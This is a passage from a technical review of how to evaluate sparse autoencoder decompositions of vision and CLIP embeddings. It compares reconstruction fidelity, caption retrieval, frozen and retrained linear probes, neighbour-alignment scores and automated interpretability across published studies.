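The choice between "dog" and "car" is as clear as before, but the caption with the blue collar now ranks above the true one. If 20 captions in the collection describe dogs in blue collars, the true caption falls from 1st to 21st, and retrieval fails for this image even at R@10.

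The narrow gap between the two captions is one reason. Another is that a sparse code is likely to lose the direction that separates these two texts, because a detail like collar colour accounts for little of the variance. As in classification, the order can change only if part of the error lies along that direction.

The number of close rivals matters too. Suppose an error has a 1% chance of putting any one close rival ahead of the true match, independently of the others. The true match stays first 98% of the time with two close rivals, but only 37% of the time with 100.

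Experiments with damaged inputs show that an embedding can, in practice, keep its category but lose its correct match. In *SPARC*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) masked the centre of images or deleted words from captions, at a damage level of 50%. They tested queries that CLIP had matched correctly and whose category a simple classifier could read from the embedding. After the damage, 22–31% of these queries still had a readable category but had lost their correct top match. These percentages don't carry over to SAEs, because masking isn't the same as reconstruction error.

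### The modality gap

The modality gap is the offset between CLIP's image and text embeddings, and SpLiCE corrects for it by subtracting averages. For unit-length CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings of COCO, Dhimoïla and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding. Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity averages around 0.3 between two COCO images or two captions, and near zero between an image and a caption.

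The gap doesn't prevent retrieval, because ranking depends only on which candidate is closest, however far away all of them are. But it makes the result depend on which side the evaluator decomposes. If the reconstruction adds an error e to an image embedding x, its score with a caption t becomes

(x + e) · t = x · t + e · t

Suppose e is the same for every image, as it would be if the SAE slightly misplaced the average image. For a given caption, e · t is then the same for every image, so text-to-image rankings don't change. For a given image, e · t differs from caption to caption, so image-to-text rankings can change. (This ignores the rescaling of embeddings to length 1, which can alter both.)

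Decomposing the captions as well adds an error f to each caption:

(x + e) · (t + f) = x · t + e · t + x · f + e · f

A low score could then come from the images, the captions or both. To test a decomposition of the image encoder alone, an evaluator should leave the captions as they are.

Dhimoïla and colleagues found that a shared offset can substantially reduce retrieval accuracy. They reconstructed image and caption embeddings, subtracted each modality's average, and added the same random direction to every embedding. Across six models, average R@1 on COCO was 9.9 points lower than for the plain reconstructions. Subtracting the averages without adding anything raised it by 0.4 points.

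### Retrieval from reconstructed embeddings

The 2024 SpLiCE paper by Bhalla and colleagues includes an early test of retrieval, using a dictionary of CLIP's embeddings of common words and phrases. They measured R@1, R@5 and R@10 for image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval on sets of 1,024 COCO samples. With very sparse codes, the word dictionary did better than random directions and learned dictionaries. With more than about 30 active concepts, dictionaries learned from images did slightly better than the word dictionary at text-to-image retrieval.

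This qualifies SpLiCE's good classification results. A short list of words summarizes a photograph efficiently, but when the code can hold more detail, directions learned from images seem to capture some detail that common words do not.

Dhimoïla and colleagues provide a fuller comparison that includes scores for the original embeddings. They trained SAEs on a million embeddings from a web dataset of images and captions. Each code has 20 active latents, which the encoder picks one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. An added penalty encourages an image and its caption to have similar codes. For retrieval and classification, they reconstructed both the image and text embeddings.

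| Model | Variance explained | COCO R@1, original | COCO R@1, reconstructed | ImageNet accuracy, original | ImageNet accuracy, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 83.7% | 71% | 53.4% | 60% | 35.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 78.7% | 74% | 56.6% | 73% | 47.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 74.2% | 77% | 61.7% | 63% | 40.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.7% | 81% | 67.8% | 72% | 50.4% |
| SigLIP | 78.4% | 81% | 63.6% | 73% | 46.6% |
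| SigLIP2 | 88.5% | 81% | 63.6% | 75% | 44.8% |

Retrieval fell by 13 to 18 points in every model, but classification fell by more, 22 to 30 points, so retrieval is not always the harder test. Here each query had only 256 candidates, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many similar animals. The SAEs' training data may also matter, since web captions are probably more like COCO captions than lists of species.

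Variance explained is again a poor predictor of how much retrieval performance each model keeps. The two OpenCLIP models have the lowest variance explained but kept the largest shares of their original R@1, 80% and 84%. SigLIP2 has the highest variance explained and kept 79%.

Dhimoïla and colleagues then tested what the modality gap consists of. They called a latent unimodal if either images alone or captions alone accounted for over 95% of its average squared activation, and bimodal otherwise. Removing the unimodal latents from the reconstructions closed most of the gap. For CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO, the distance between the image and caption averages fell from 0.81 to 0.15.

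They conclude that deleting the latents that look specific to images or captions doesn't harm performance. ImageNet accuracy did rise by 0.7 points on average over the six models, but R@1 on COCO fell in all six, by 5.2 points on average and by 10.4 points for CLIP ViT-B/32. Closing the offset can't explain this loss, because subtracting the averages also removes much of the offset and didn't reduce average R@1. Some of the deleted latents must therefore carry information that helps to match images with captions, which a classification test alone would not reveal.

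### Retrieval from codes

An evaluator can also skip the reconstructions and compute the cosine similarity between an image's latent activations and a caption's. This is a different test, because it works only if the same latent represents a concept in both images and text.

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) show why that often fails. They trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, then looked for pairs of latents that were active on matching images and captions. Even strongly correlated pairs usually pointed in different directions. For example, two latents that responded to baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine between their directions was only 0.58.

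An SAE trained on both images and captions has two ways to handle such a concept. It can use a separate latent for each direction, which reconstructs both accurately but gives an image of baseball and the word "baseball" different codes. Or it can use one latent, whose best direction lies halfway between the two. If ρ is the cosine between the two directions, the share of squared length that the single latent misses is

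(1 − ρ) / 2

For the baseball pair, that is 21%. Making the codes agree therefore costs reconstruction accuracy.

Lee and colleagues use a group-sparse loss from earlier work to encourage the SAE to represent an image and its caption with the same latents. For each latent, the loss adds √(a² + b²), where a is the latent's activation on the image and b is its activation on the caption. If the image and caption each activate one latent with strength 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 when the latents are different and √2, or about 1.41, when they are the same.

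Lee and colleagues compared this loss with several alternatives, including the alignment penalty from Dhimoïla and colleagues. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on the embeddings of 2.8 million image-caption pairs. In one alternative they trained separate image and text SAEs, and then renumbered the text latents so that each had the same number as the image latent it correlated with. All the retrieval and classification scores come from codes, not reconstructions. These are the results for CLIP ViT-L/14, averaged over three runs:

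| Method | Squared error on COCO | Image-to-text R@1 | Text-to-image R@1 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.119 | 18.2% | 9.9% | 38.9% |
| Shared SAE, alignment penalty | 0.119 | 16.8% | 9.4% | 39.4% |
| Shared SAE, group-sparse loss | 0.137 | 14.2% | 8.2% | 45.0% |
| Separate SAEs | 0.117 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, renumbered | 0.117 | 22.6% | 15.3% | 35.9% |

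Their tables omit the undecomposed model. Qin and colleagues' scores of 56.4% and 36.5% can serve as baselines for retrieval, and Dhimoïla and colleagues' score of 73% can serve as one for ImageNet, although the test settings may differ slightly. Every set of codes scores far below these baselines.

The group-sparse loss raised accuracy by 6.1 points over the plain shared SAE, while image-to-text R@1 fell by 4.0 points and squared error rose by 15%. These changes are much larger than the variation between runs. Renumbered separate SAEs show the opposite pattern, with better retrieval and lower accuracy. Leaving out the separate SAEs that failed on both tests, the two scores rank the remaining four methods in exactly opposite orders. (The difference in accuracy between the plain shared SAE and the one with the alignment penalty is within the variation between runs.)

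The conflict also appears in OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, where the group-sparse loss raised accuracy from 50.9% to 53.9% but lowered image-to-text R@1 from 26.5% to 23.7%. It doesn't appear in two smaller models. In CLIP ViT-B/32, accuracy rose from 15.7% to 26.6% and R@1 rose from 6.1% to 7.1%, and OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 also improved on both. The image and text codes of the smaller models may have had so little in common that any sharing helped. In the larger models the codes already matched better, so merging latents may have removed distinctions that retrieval needs.

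The two rows for separate SAEs show that these scores depend little on fidelity. Renumbering the latents leaves every reconstruction the same but raises image-to-text R@1 from 0.0% to 22.6%. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that the SAEs lost the information, and the gap between 22.6% and the original model's 56.4% doesn't measure how much they lost. Retrieval from codes is a good test of whether one latent represents the same concept in images and text. An evaluator has to use reconstructions to test whether a decomposition preserves CLIP's own matches.

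Lee and colleagues also argue that a modality gap implies that at least one concept has different directions for images and text. Their proof assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, so some of the gap could come from content found only in the image. Both explanations may be partly right. If some concepts do have separate image and text directions, an SAE could represent each with two latents that look unimodal, and deleting those latents would harm retrieval, as it did for Dhimoïla and colleagues.

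### Sparse CLIP

Retrieval can also suffer when there is no reconstruction. Qin and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch to produce sparse final embeddings. They changed ordinary CLIP training in two ways, adding a ReLU after the last layer and making the embedding 72 times wider than usual, with 55,296 numbers. The models learned from 2.2 billion image-text pairs with CLIP's usual contrastive loss.

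| Model | Active share | Average accuracy, six general datasets | ImageNet accuracy | COCO image-to-text R@1 | COCO text-to-image R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense baseline | 100% | 75.1% | 78.0% | 62.7% | 45.5% |
| Sparse | 0.66% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 59.9% | 43.7% |
| Sparse+ | 0.47% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 57.0% | 41.8% |

The sparse models matched or slightly beat the dense model on average accuracy, though not on ImageNet. They were worse at both image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval, and the sparser model's drop was about twice as large. Most of the less sparse model's image-to-text drop was at the very top of the ranking, since its R@5 was 83.0%, against 83.2% for the dense model.

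Qin and colleagues suggest that the sparse models focus on the main subject of an image, while COCO captions usually mention several things. Consistent with this, the sparse models were more accurate than the dense one at classifying the contents of a box drawn around one object (55.5% and 56.0%, compared with 53.3%).

Sparsity may not be the only cause of worse retrieval. To make the embeddings sparser, Qin and colleagues lowered the cap on the factor by which CLIP multiplies cosine similarities. A smaller factor makes the loss less sensitive to incorrect matches that score almost as high as the correct one, so this could harm retrieval even if the embeddings stayed dense. Training a dense model with the same cap would separate the two effects.

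Sparse CLIP doesn't decompose an existing model, so these results aren't evidence about fidelity. The dense baseline is a separate network, and the sparse models weren't trained to reproduce its embeddings. The comparison still helps in interpreting the other studies, because it suggests that a sparse code can support good classification and yet be worse for distinguishing detailed scenes, even when it is trained directly to match images with text.

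Qin and colleagues also tested an SAE from *Prisma*, using it to reconstruct only the image side of CLIP ViT-B/32. Average accuracy on the same six datasets fell from 57.5% to 56.6%. They give no retrieval score for this SAE, so it is unclear whether its reconstructions also keep the details that distinguish one caption from another.

### What retrieval adds, and a substitute for models without text

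Retrieval is most useful alongside accuracy when there are many similar candidates. A decomposition that keeps accuracy but loses R@1 probably preserves the main category and loses attributes, secondary objects or relations between objects. It could support a claim that CLIP recognises dogs, but it would be a poor basis for claims about how CLIP represents a whole scene.

R@k has the same weakness as accuracy, because queries the reconstruction fixes can offset queries it breaks. Mao and colleagues avoid this by following only the queries the model originally matched correctly. They also measure the margin, the similarity of the best correct match minus that of the closest wrong one. A shrinking margin can reveal damage before the top result changes.

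None of this works directly on DINO or a supervised classifier, which have no text encoder and so no caption embeddings to rank. Image-to-image neighbours are a possible substitute. The evaluator finds the k images closest to a query image, first with the original embeddings and then with the reconstructions, and computes

neighbour overlap = images in both lists / k

If 7 of the 10 nearest images stay the same, the overlap is 70%. Overlap needs no labels and, like prediction agreement, compares the decomposition with the model's own behaviour. Zaigrajew and colleagues used a related measure of neighbour alignment for their Matryoshka SAEs.

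Neighbour overlap is a weaker check than caption retrieval in one respect, which is that an SAE could reproduce most neighbours by getting one very large component right. This is because the distance between two images, like variance explained, is a sum of squares over all directions. Caption retrieval is more independent of variance explained because it depends on the details people chose to describe. Subtracting the average embedding and reporting the overlap outside the first component would reduce the problem.

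Embeddings can also move without changing the rankings much. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested searches in which the query is a photograph of clothing plus a caption describing a change, such as a different colour, and the target is another photograph. With CLIP ViT-L/14, removing the caption's unimodal latents barely changed recall (74.3% before, 75.0% after) but moved the queries much closer to real image embeddings. A classifier based on the distance to the tenth-nearest image could tell queries from real images 95% of the time before the removal and 76% after. If a similar shift occurred at a middle layer of DINO, later layers might respond to it even if every image kept its neighbours.

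CLIP supports both neighbour overlap and caption R@k, so we can use it to check whether the first is a good substitute for the second. If both metrics rank a set of CLIP SAEs in the same order, there is some reason to trust neighbour overlap on DINO.

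## Does a probe trained on the original activations still work on the decomposition?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a score w · x + c for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Here x is an activation, and the weights w and the constant c are learned from labelled examples. Researchers can train a probe on the original activations and apply it unchanged to the reconstructions, which is called a frozen probe, or they can train a new one on the reconstructions or the codes, which is called a retrained probe.

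The frozen probe tests whether information is still where a later layer or classifier would read it, while the retrained probe tests only whether a linear classifier can still extract it. A model's later layers don't adapt to an SAE, so the frozen probe more closely matches what happens inside the model.

### A rotation that only the frozen probe detects

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first is the image's brightness, which varies a lot, and the second is 1 for striped images and −1 for plain ones. A probe trained on these activations classifies an image as striped when the second number is positive. Now suppose the reconstruction rotates every activation by about 16 degrees.

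| Image | Original | Reconstruction | Frozen probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, bright | (10, 1) | (9.32, 3.76) | striped |
| Striped, dark | (−10, 1) | (−9.88, −1.84) | plain (wrong) |
| Plain, bright | (10, −1) | (9.88, 1.84) | striped (wrong) |
| Plain, dark | (−10, −1) | (−9.32, −3.76) | plain |

The frozen probe is right half the time, which is chance. A retrained probe can get all four right by answering "striped" when 0.96 times the second number minus 0.28 times the first is positive. The FVU is only 0.08 (92% of variance explained), so it barely reflects the frozen probe's failure. The rotation does so much damage because it mixes a little of the large variation in brightness into the direction the probe uses for stripes.

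A retrained probe also has an advantage when it learns from codes. Since the reconstruction is x̂ = Dz + b, any probe on reconstructions is also a probe on codes:

w · x̂ + c = (Dᵀw) · z + (w · b + c)

The best probe on codes therefore fits its training images at least as well as the best probe on reconstructions, which fits them at least as well as the frozen probe. A probe on codes can even do better than one on the original activations, because the code is much wider and the encoder is non-linear. If a retrained probe on codes fails, the SAE has probably lost the information or made it hard to extract, but even if the probe succeeds, the reconstruction may be useless to the rest of the model.

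### Frozen probes on CLIP embeddings

Zaigrajew and colleagues used a frozen probe to compare SAEs for the final image embeddings of CLIP ViT-L/14. They trained the SAEs on a collection of web images and the probe on original embeddings of ImageNet images. They then applied the probe to each original embedding and its reconstruction, and measured prediction agreement (which they call accuracy) and KL divergence. These are the results for dictionaries eight times as wide as the embedding:

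| SAE | Active latents | FVU | Agreement | KL, millionths | CKNNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.03 | 8% | 0.185 | 93.6% | 50.5 | 0.727 |
| TopK, k = 64 | 5% | 0.172 | 93.0% | 60.1 | 0.762 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 10% | 0.011 | 98.7% | 2.71 | 0.874 |
| Matryoshka, sparser version | 17% | 0.007 | 98.7% | 3.13 | 0.809 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 35% | 0.004 | 99.4% | 0.66 | 0.781 |
| Matryoshka, denser version | 25% | 0.002 | 99.5% | 0.35 | 0.848 |
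| ReLU, λ = 0.001 | 45% | 0.002 | 99.5% | 0.36 | 0.822 |

The TopK SAE with k = 64 changed the probe's prediction on 7% of images, while the ReLU SAE with λ = 0.003 changed it on 0.6%. But the ReLU SAE had about seven times as many active latents.

Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that FVU and cosine similarity track the probe's results well, but for FVU this holds only when the differences are large. The ReLU SAE with λ = 0.03 has a higher FVU than the TopK SAE with k = 64, yet does better on both agreement and KL. The sparser Matryoshka SAE has a lower FVU than the TopK SAE with k = 256 but a higher KL.

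The KL values look too small. A divergence of 60 millionths of a nat would normally mean that the two sets of probabilities are almost identical, which is hard to reconcile with 7% of answers changing. The calculation may have averaged over the 1,000 classes, as PyTorch does by default, instead of summing over them. In that case the true value is about 0.06 nats. The SAEs would rank the same either way, but the values can't be compared with those from other papers.

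The agreement figures may also be slightly too high, because the test images come from ImageNet's training set. The probe was probably trained on that set, and classifiers tend to be more confident on images they have already seen. The figures also don't cover other kinds of input, such as captions, on which the TopK SAE with k = 64 had an FVU of 0.760.

Agreement matters most when a study draws conclusions about an existing classifier. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a gender classifier on CLIP embeddings of celebrity photographs. They then increased one SAE latent at a time, decoded the result, and applied the unchanged classifier. Increasing the "bearded" or "glasses" latent moved the classifier's output towards male, and increasing the "blonde" latent moved it towards female. The baseline for such an experiment is how far the classifier's outputs move when the SAE reconstructs the embeddings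 with no latent edited.

### Why nearest-neighbour alignment gives a different ranking

The last column of the table is centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA), which measures whether images that are close together in CLIP's embedding space are also close together in the space of codes. Zaigrajew and colleagues calculated it on random sets of 10,000 images, in three steps:

1. For every pair of images i and j, compute the inner product of their embeddings and subtract the average for image i. Call the result K(i, j). Do the same with their codes to get L(i, j).
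2. Keep only the pairs in which j is among the 10 nearest neighbours of i in both spaces.
3. Add up K(i, j) × L(i, j) over those pairs, and call the sum A(K, L).

The score is then

CKNNA = A(K, L) / √(A(K, K) × A(L, L))

so two identical spaces score 1. (The formula in the paper's appendix divides by sums over all pairs, not just neighbours. Even identical spaces would then score far below 1, so the reported scores suggest that the actual calculation used the version above.)

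The SAEs rank differently by CKNNA than by FVU. The TopK SAE with k = 256 has the highest CKNNA of the seven but only the fifth-lowest FVU. Zaigrajew and colleagues present CKNNA as evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are good at preserving semantic structure, and both of their Matryoshka SAEs do score well, though lower than this TopK SAE.

The rankings can differ because CKNNA uses codes, while FVU and the frozen probe use reconstructions. Suppose a dictionary contains two nearly identical directions, (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.14), and two images have the embeddings (5, 0) and (4.95, 0.7). An SAE can reconstruct both embeddings exactly with the codes (5, 0) and (0, 5). These codes have no active latent in common, so their similarity is zero even though the reconstructions are very close.

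Something like this may happen in wide dictionaries. When Zaigrajew and colleagues made the dictionary 32 times as wide as the embedding, the ReLU SAE with λ = 0.001 still had an FVU of 0.004 and an agreement of 99.3%, but its CKNNA fell from 0.822 to 0.493. They also trained the widest SAEs for 20 epochs instead of 30, which may have contributed to the drop. A low CKNNA is a problem for someone who wants to search for similar images by their codes, but it isn't evidence that the reconstruction has lost anything.

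### A frozen probe after substitution at an inner layer

No layers follow CLIP's final embeddings, so only the probe uses the reconstruction. *Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) combines a frozen probe with substitution inside a model. The paper is mainly about choosing training images using SAE codes, but it first compares six SAEs for DINOv3-B, a successor to DINO. The researchers replaced the patch tokens at layer 11 with reconstructions, ran the rest of the model, and applied the same ImageNet probe to the outputs with and without the substitution.

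| SAE | Active latents | FVU | Cosine | KL | Drop in accuracy | CKNNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.1 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 2.87 | 51 points | 0.28 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.01 | 151 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 6 points | 0.46 |
| TopK, k = 16 | 16 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 9 points | 0.59 |
| TopK, k = 32 | 32 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 6 points | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK, k = 16 | 16 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 9 points | 0.64 |
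| BatchTopK, k = 32 | 32 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 6 points | 0.52 |

Cosine similarity is the least informative measure here. The sparsest ReLU SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.91, which many papers would report as a good reconstruction, but substituting its reconstruction for the original activations lowers accuracy by 51 points. Its FVU of 0.60 shows the problem much more clearly.

The gap between the two scores suggests that the activations share a large component. A cosine of 0.91 corresponds to missing about 17% of the squared length, while an FVU of 0.60 means missing 60% of the variance. Both can be true if variance makes up only about 29% of the squared length and the average activation makes up the rest. In the other five rows, the variance share works out to between about 25% and 30%. An SAE that outputs little more than the average activation can therefore have a high cosine.

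FVU and the probe again rank close cases differently. The ReLU SAE with λ = 0.01 has a lower FVU than the TopK SAE with k = 32, but its KL is slightly higher and its drop in accuracy is the same. It also uses almost five times as many active latents.

The TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with k = 32 have almost identical FVU, cosine, KL and accuracy, but their CKNNA scores are 0.69 and 0.52. Doubling k raised CKNNA for TopK and lowered it for BatchTopK, although fidelity improved for both. Part of these differences could be variation between training runs, since there was only one SAE per setting. Zhang and colleagues chose the TopK SAE with k = 32 partly for its CKNNA, which is reasonable because their method looks for an image's nearest neighbours among the codes.

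The test may be easier to pass than it looks, because the substitution happens at layer 11 of DINOv3-B's twelve layers and very little of the model runs afterward. If the probe reads the CLS token, that token keeps its original activation at layer 11, so the substituted patches can affect it only through the final attention step.

### Retrained probes on new kinds of images

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on SAE codes of the final summary vectors from DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet. They trained both the SAEs and the classifiers on ImageNet, then tested the classifiers on ImageNet's validation images and on four sets with different kinds of images: new photographs (V2), pencil sketches (S), photographs chosen because they fool classifiers (A), and artistic renditions such as paintings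 and cartoons (R).

| Input to the classifier | ImageNet | V2 | S | A | R | Average of the four new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 | 67.6 |
| DINOv2 codes | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 55.8 |
| CLIP codes | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 | 55.4 |
| ResNet | 80.1 | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 | 32.4 |
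| ResNet codes | 78.3 | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 |

The table only partly supports Olson and colleagues' conclusion that SAEs improve generalisation to new kinds of images. Codes did better in five of the twelve comparisons on new sets and worse in seven, and the average over the four sets fell for all three models. The largest gain (3.6 points, on the photographs chosen to fool classifiers) and the largest loss (8.8 points, on artistic renditions) were both for DINOv2.

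That loss may come from the SAE's training data. Training on ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, does little to make an SAE preserve directions that vary mainly between paintings. But then accuracy on sketches should also have fallen, and it rose by 1.2 points. Applying a frozen probe to the reconstructions of both sets would separate what the SAE loses from what the new classifier learns.

The gains on ImageNet aren't evidence of fidelity either. The code is eight times as wide as the activation, so the classifier has eight times as many weights per class. Width alone probably doesn't explain the gains, though, since SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty gave results close to those of the original activations. The classifiers on the original activations may also have been undertrained, since Olson and colleagues used the same training settings for every classifier and note that more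 tuning might raise the baseline.

They also found that CLIP's accuracy fell when the sparsity penalty was high, and that heavily penalised SAEs could recover high accuracy if the classifier used the encoder's output before the activation function. We learn little about the SAE from this recovery, because that output is a linear transformation of the original activation, so a linear classifier on it is also a linear classifier on the activation. However, the recovery does suggest that the information is lost when the activation function sets latents to zero.

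Probes on a few latents usually do worse than probes on the original activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested how well latents in a language model detect whether a question is answerable. On data like the training data, the best latents reached about 0.8 accuracy, compared with 0.9 for linear probes. Results on other datasets were uneven, although a few latents matched the linear probe on one of them.

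*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar gap on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. A linear classifier on the original activations had an F1 score (combining precision and recall) of 0.998, while the best combinations of latents had 0.897 for a TopK SAE and 0.752 for a ReLU SAE. The classifier received more supervision than the combinations of latents, so the gap may overstate how much the SAEs lost.

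### Medical images and the random-weight control

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* uses retrained probes on about 910,000 CT and MRI slices. It trained SAEs on embeddings from BiomedParse, a medical image model, and from DINOv3. pwesp's published code, *SAIL*, fits separate logistic regressions to the original embeddings and to the SAE codes for five tasks: scan type, slice orientation, patient sex, patient age group, and which anatomical structures are visible. The test scans come from three institutions that supplied no training scans, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising a particular hospital's scanner.

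The score is AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The original embeddings had an AUC of 0.907 for BiomedParse and 0.912 for DINOv3, and the best codes kept 90.2% and 93.0% of that. These percentages sound better than they are, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5, or 55% of 0.907. A fairer measure counts only the part above chance:

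share kept = (AUC of codes − 0.5) / (AUC of original − 0.5)

By this measure, the codes kept about 78% for BiomedParse and 85% for DINOv3. The study reports that ten latents kept 87.8% and 82.4% of the original AUC, which correspond to 73% and 61% of the part above chance. That is a lot for ten latents, but the loss is substantial.

As a control, the study trained SAEs on embeddings from a BiomedParse model with random weights. Their R² reached 0.915, within the range for the trained model (0.890 to 0.941), but the AUC of their codes was at most 0.651. The study concludes that good reconstruction is not enough to show that codes are semantically useful. This result doesn't make R² a poor measure of fidelity, because the untrained model had learned no anatomy for an SAE to preserve.

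The study doesn't report the AUC of a probe on the random model's original embeddings, so it's unclear how much the SAEs lost. If that AUC was about 0.65, the codes kept nearly all of the embeddings' information about scan type. If it was 0.85, they lost more than half of the AUC above chance. An AUC of 0.85 is possible because even random weights pass on some information about brightness and layout, which could help identify the type of scan.

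Randomising the image model tests whether a score depends on what that model has learned. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept parts of the SAE at their random starting values, which tests whether the score depends on what the SAE has learned.

DINOv3 also had a lower R² than BiomedParse (0.649 versus 0.841) but a higher AUC, which the study takes as evidence that an approximate reconstruction can preserve what a task needs. The claim is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. R² isn't comparable between models, and the probes used the codes rather than the reconstructions that R² describes.

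### Choosing labels that can reveal a loss

A probe can detect damage only if its labels depend on what the SAE loses. CT and MRI scans, for example, differ in overall appearance, so almost any code will distinguish them. Predicting a patient's age group probably depends on subtler details. The average score over both tasks can stay high when the age probe fails, so researchers should report each task separately.

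When labels are easy to predict, probe accuracy can hide differences between SAEs. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) trained probes on SAE codes for 100 ImageNet classes, using SAEs with 10, 32 or 64 active latents and several dictionary sizes. Nearly all the accuracies for DINOv3 and all those for BLIP2, an image-text model, were above 0.9. These accuracies were enough to confirm that the probes worked before deleting latents, which was their purpose, but they make it hard to tell which SAE preserves more. Chanin's language-model probes saturated in the same way.

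Retrieval scores can saturate too. In the medical-imaging study, a search using only the most active latent found images whose average cosine similarity to the query was 0.929 for BiomedParse, compared with 0.976 for a search using the whole embedding. The first score is 95% of the second, which may overstate the quality of the latent's matches, because randomly chosen images might also score highly if any two scans have similar embeddings. A comparison with the score for random images would show how much the latent contributes.

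Labels are most informative when a probe on the original activations scores well above chance but clearly below the maximum, and when the classes differ in small details, as similar bird species do. Many classes are better than two because the probe then tests more directions.

A frozen probe's result depends on which directions the probe learned. If two directions both indicate stripes, one probe may rely mainly on the first and another on the second, with equal accuracy on the original activations. An SAE that loses only the first direction will then make the first probe fail but not the second. DINO has no classifier of its own to determine which direction matters, but training several frozen probes on different subsets of the images would show how much the result depends on the probe.

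## Do fidelity scores predict that the latents will be understandable?

High fidelity can't guarantee understandable latents. An SAE can reconstruct activations well and pass a frozen-probe test even if nobody can describe its latents. The extreme case is a dictionary that just copies the activation. Fidelity could still be a useful guide if, among the SAEs that researchers train, the more faithful ones tended to have clearer latents.

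Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found no such tendency across 27 vision SAEs, but their result depends heavily on how they scored the latents.

### Scoring latents through captions

Automated interpretability scores, such as the one in SAEBench, work directly on text, because a language model's latents are active on words. To carry the method over to images, Chiaburu and colleagues turned the images into text:

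1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and average the latent's activation over the patches in each cell.
2. Have a captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, describe the textures, shapes and colours in each cell.
3. Find the ten images on which the latent is most active. Give a language model (Gemma) the captions and activations for five of them, with activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and prompt it for a one-sentence description of the latent.
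4. Give the language model that description, along with captions for the other five images and five random ones, and have it predict the activation in all 160 cells.
5. Correlate the predictions with the true activations.

The SAE's autointerpretability score is the average correlation over 200 latents. In one example, Gemma described a latent as responding to green vegetation. Gemma predicted 9 for several cells where the true value was 5, and 0 for cells where the true value was 1 or 2. The correlation for this latent was still 0.76, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale.

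As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the cells. The average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe.

They also compared Gemma with people. Sixteen participants gave usable answers about two latents, one for branches and one for water. The participants saw the images instead of captions and rated each cell low, medium or high. On the 14 images where the latent was active, Gemma's scores correlated with the participants' at 0.62. The 95% interval was 0.13 to 0.87, so the relation could be weak or very strong.

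Both latents were also unusually clear. Gemma scored 0.66 and 0.88 on them, while the average for that SAE was 0.35. The check supports the score for two easy latents, but it can't show that the score separates clear latents from obscure ones as people would. Testing that would require dozens of latents of varying quality.

### Twenty-seven SAEs and almost no correlation

The 27 configurations combine three image encoders (DINOv2, a supervised ViT and SigLIP), three datasets (bird photographs from CUB, 100 ImageNet classes and Caltech101) and three kinds of SAE. The vanilla SAE is the ReLU type. The matching pursuit (MP) SAE picks its latents one at a time, as Dhimoïla and colleagues' encoder does. All have 12,288 latents. This table averages the published results over the three datasets:

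| SAE | Encoder | Active latents per patch | R² | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | DINOv2 | about 6,100 | 0.949 | 0.28 |
| Vanilla | ViT | about 6,100 | 0.942 | 0.17 |
| Vanilla | SigLIP | about 6,100 | 0.980 | 0.32 |
| TopK | DINOv2 | about 2,400 | 0.930 | 0.10 |
| TopK | ViT | about 2,400 | 0.925 | 0.04 |
| TopK | SigLIP | about 2,400 | 0.976 | 0.09 |
| MP | DINOv2 | 100 | 0.982 | 0.39 |
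| MP | ViT | 100 | 0.907 | 0.36 |
| MP | SigLIP | 100 | 0.960 | 0.29 |

Across the individual configurations, R² ranges from 0.89 to 0.99 and autointerpretability from 0.02 to 0.43. Chiaburu and colleagues also computed a second interpretability score, called the monosemanticity score, and several properties of the dictionary, such as how similar its directions are to one another. The two interpretability scores did not correlate strongly (above 0.6 in absolute value) with each other or with any other measure. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure of this kind is enough to verify that latents are interpretable.

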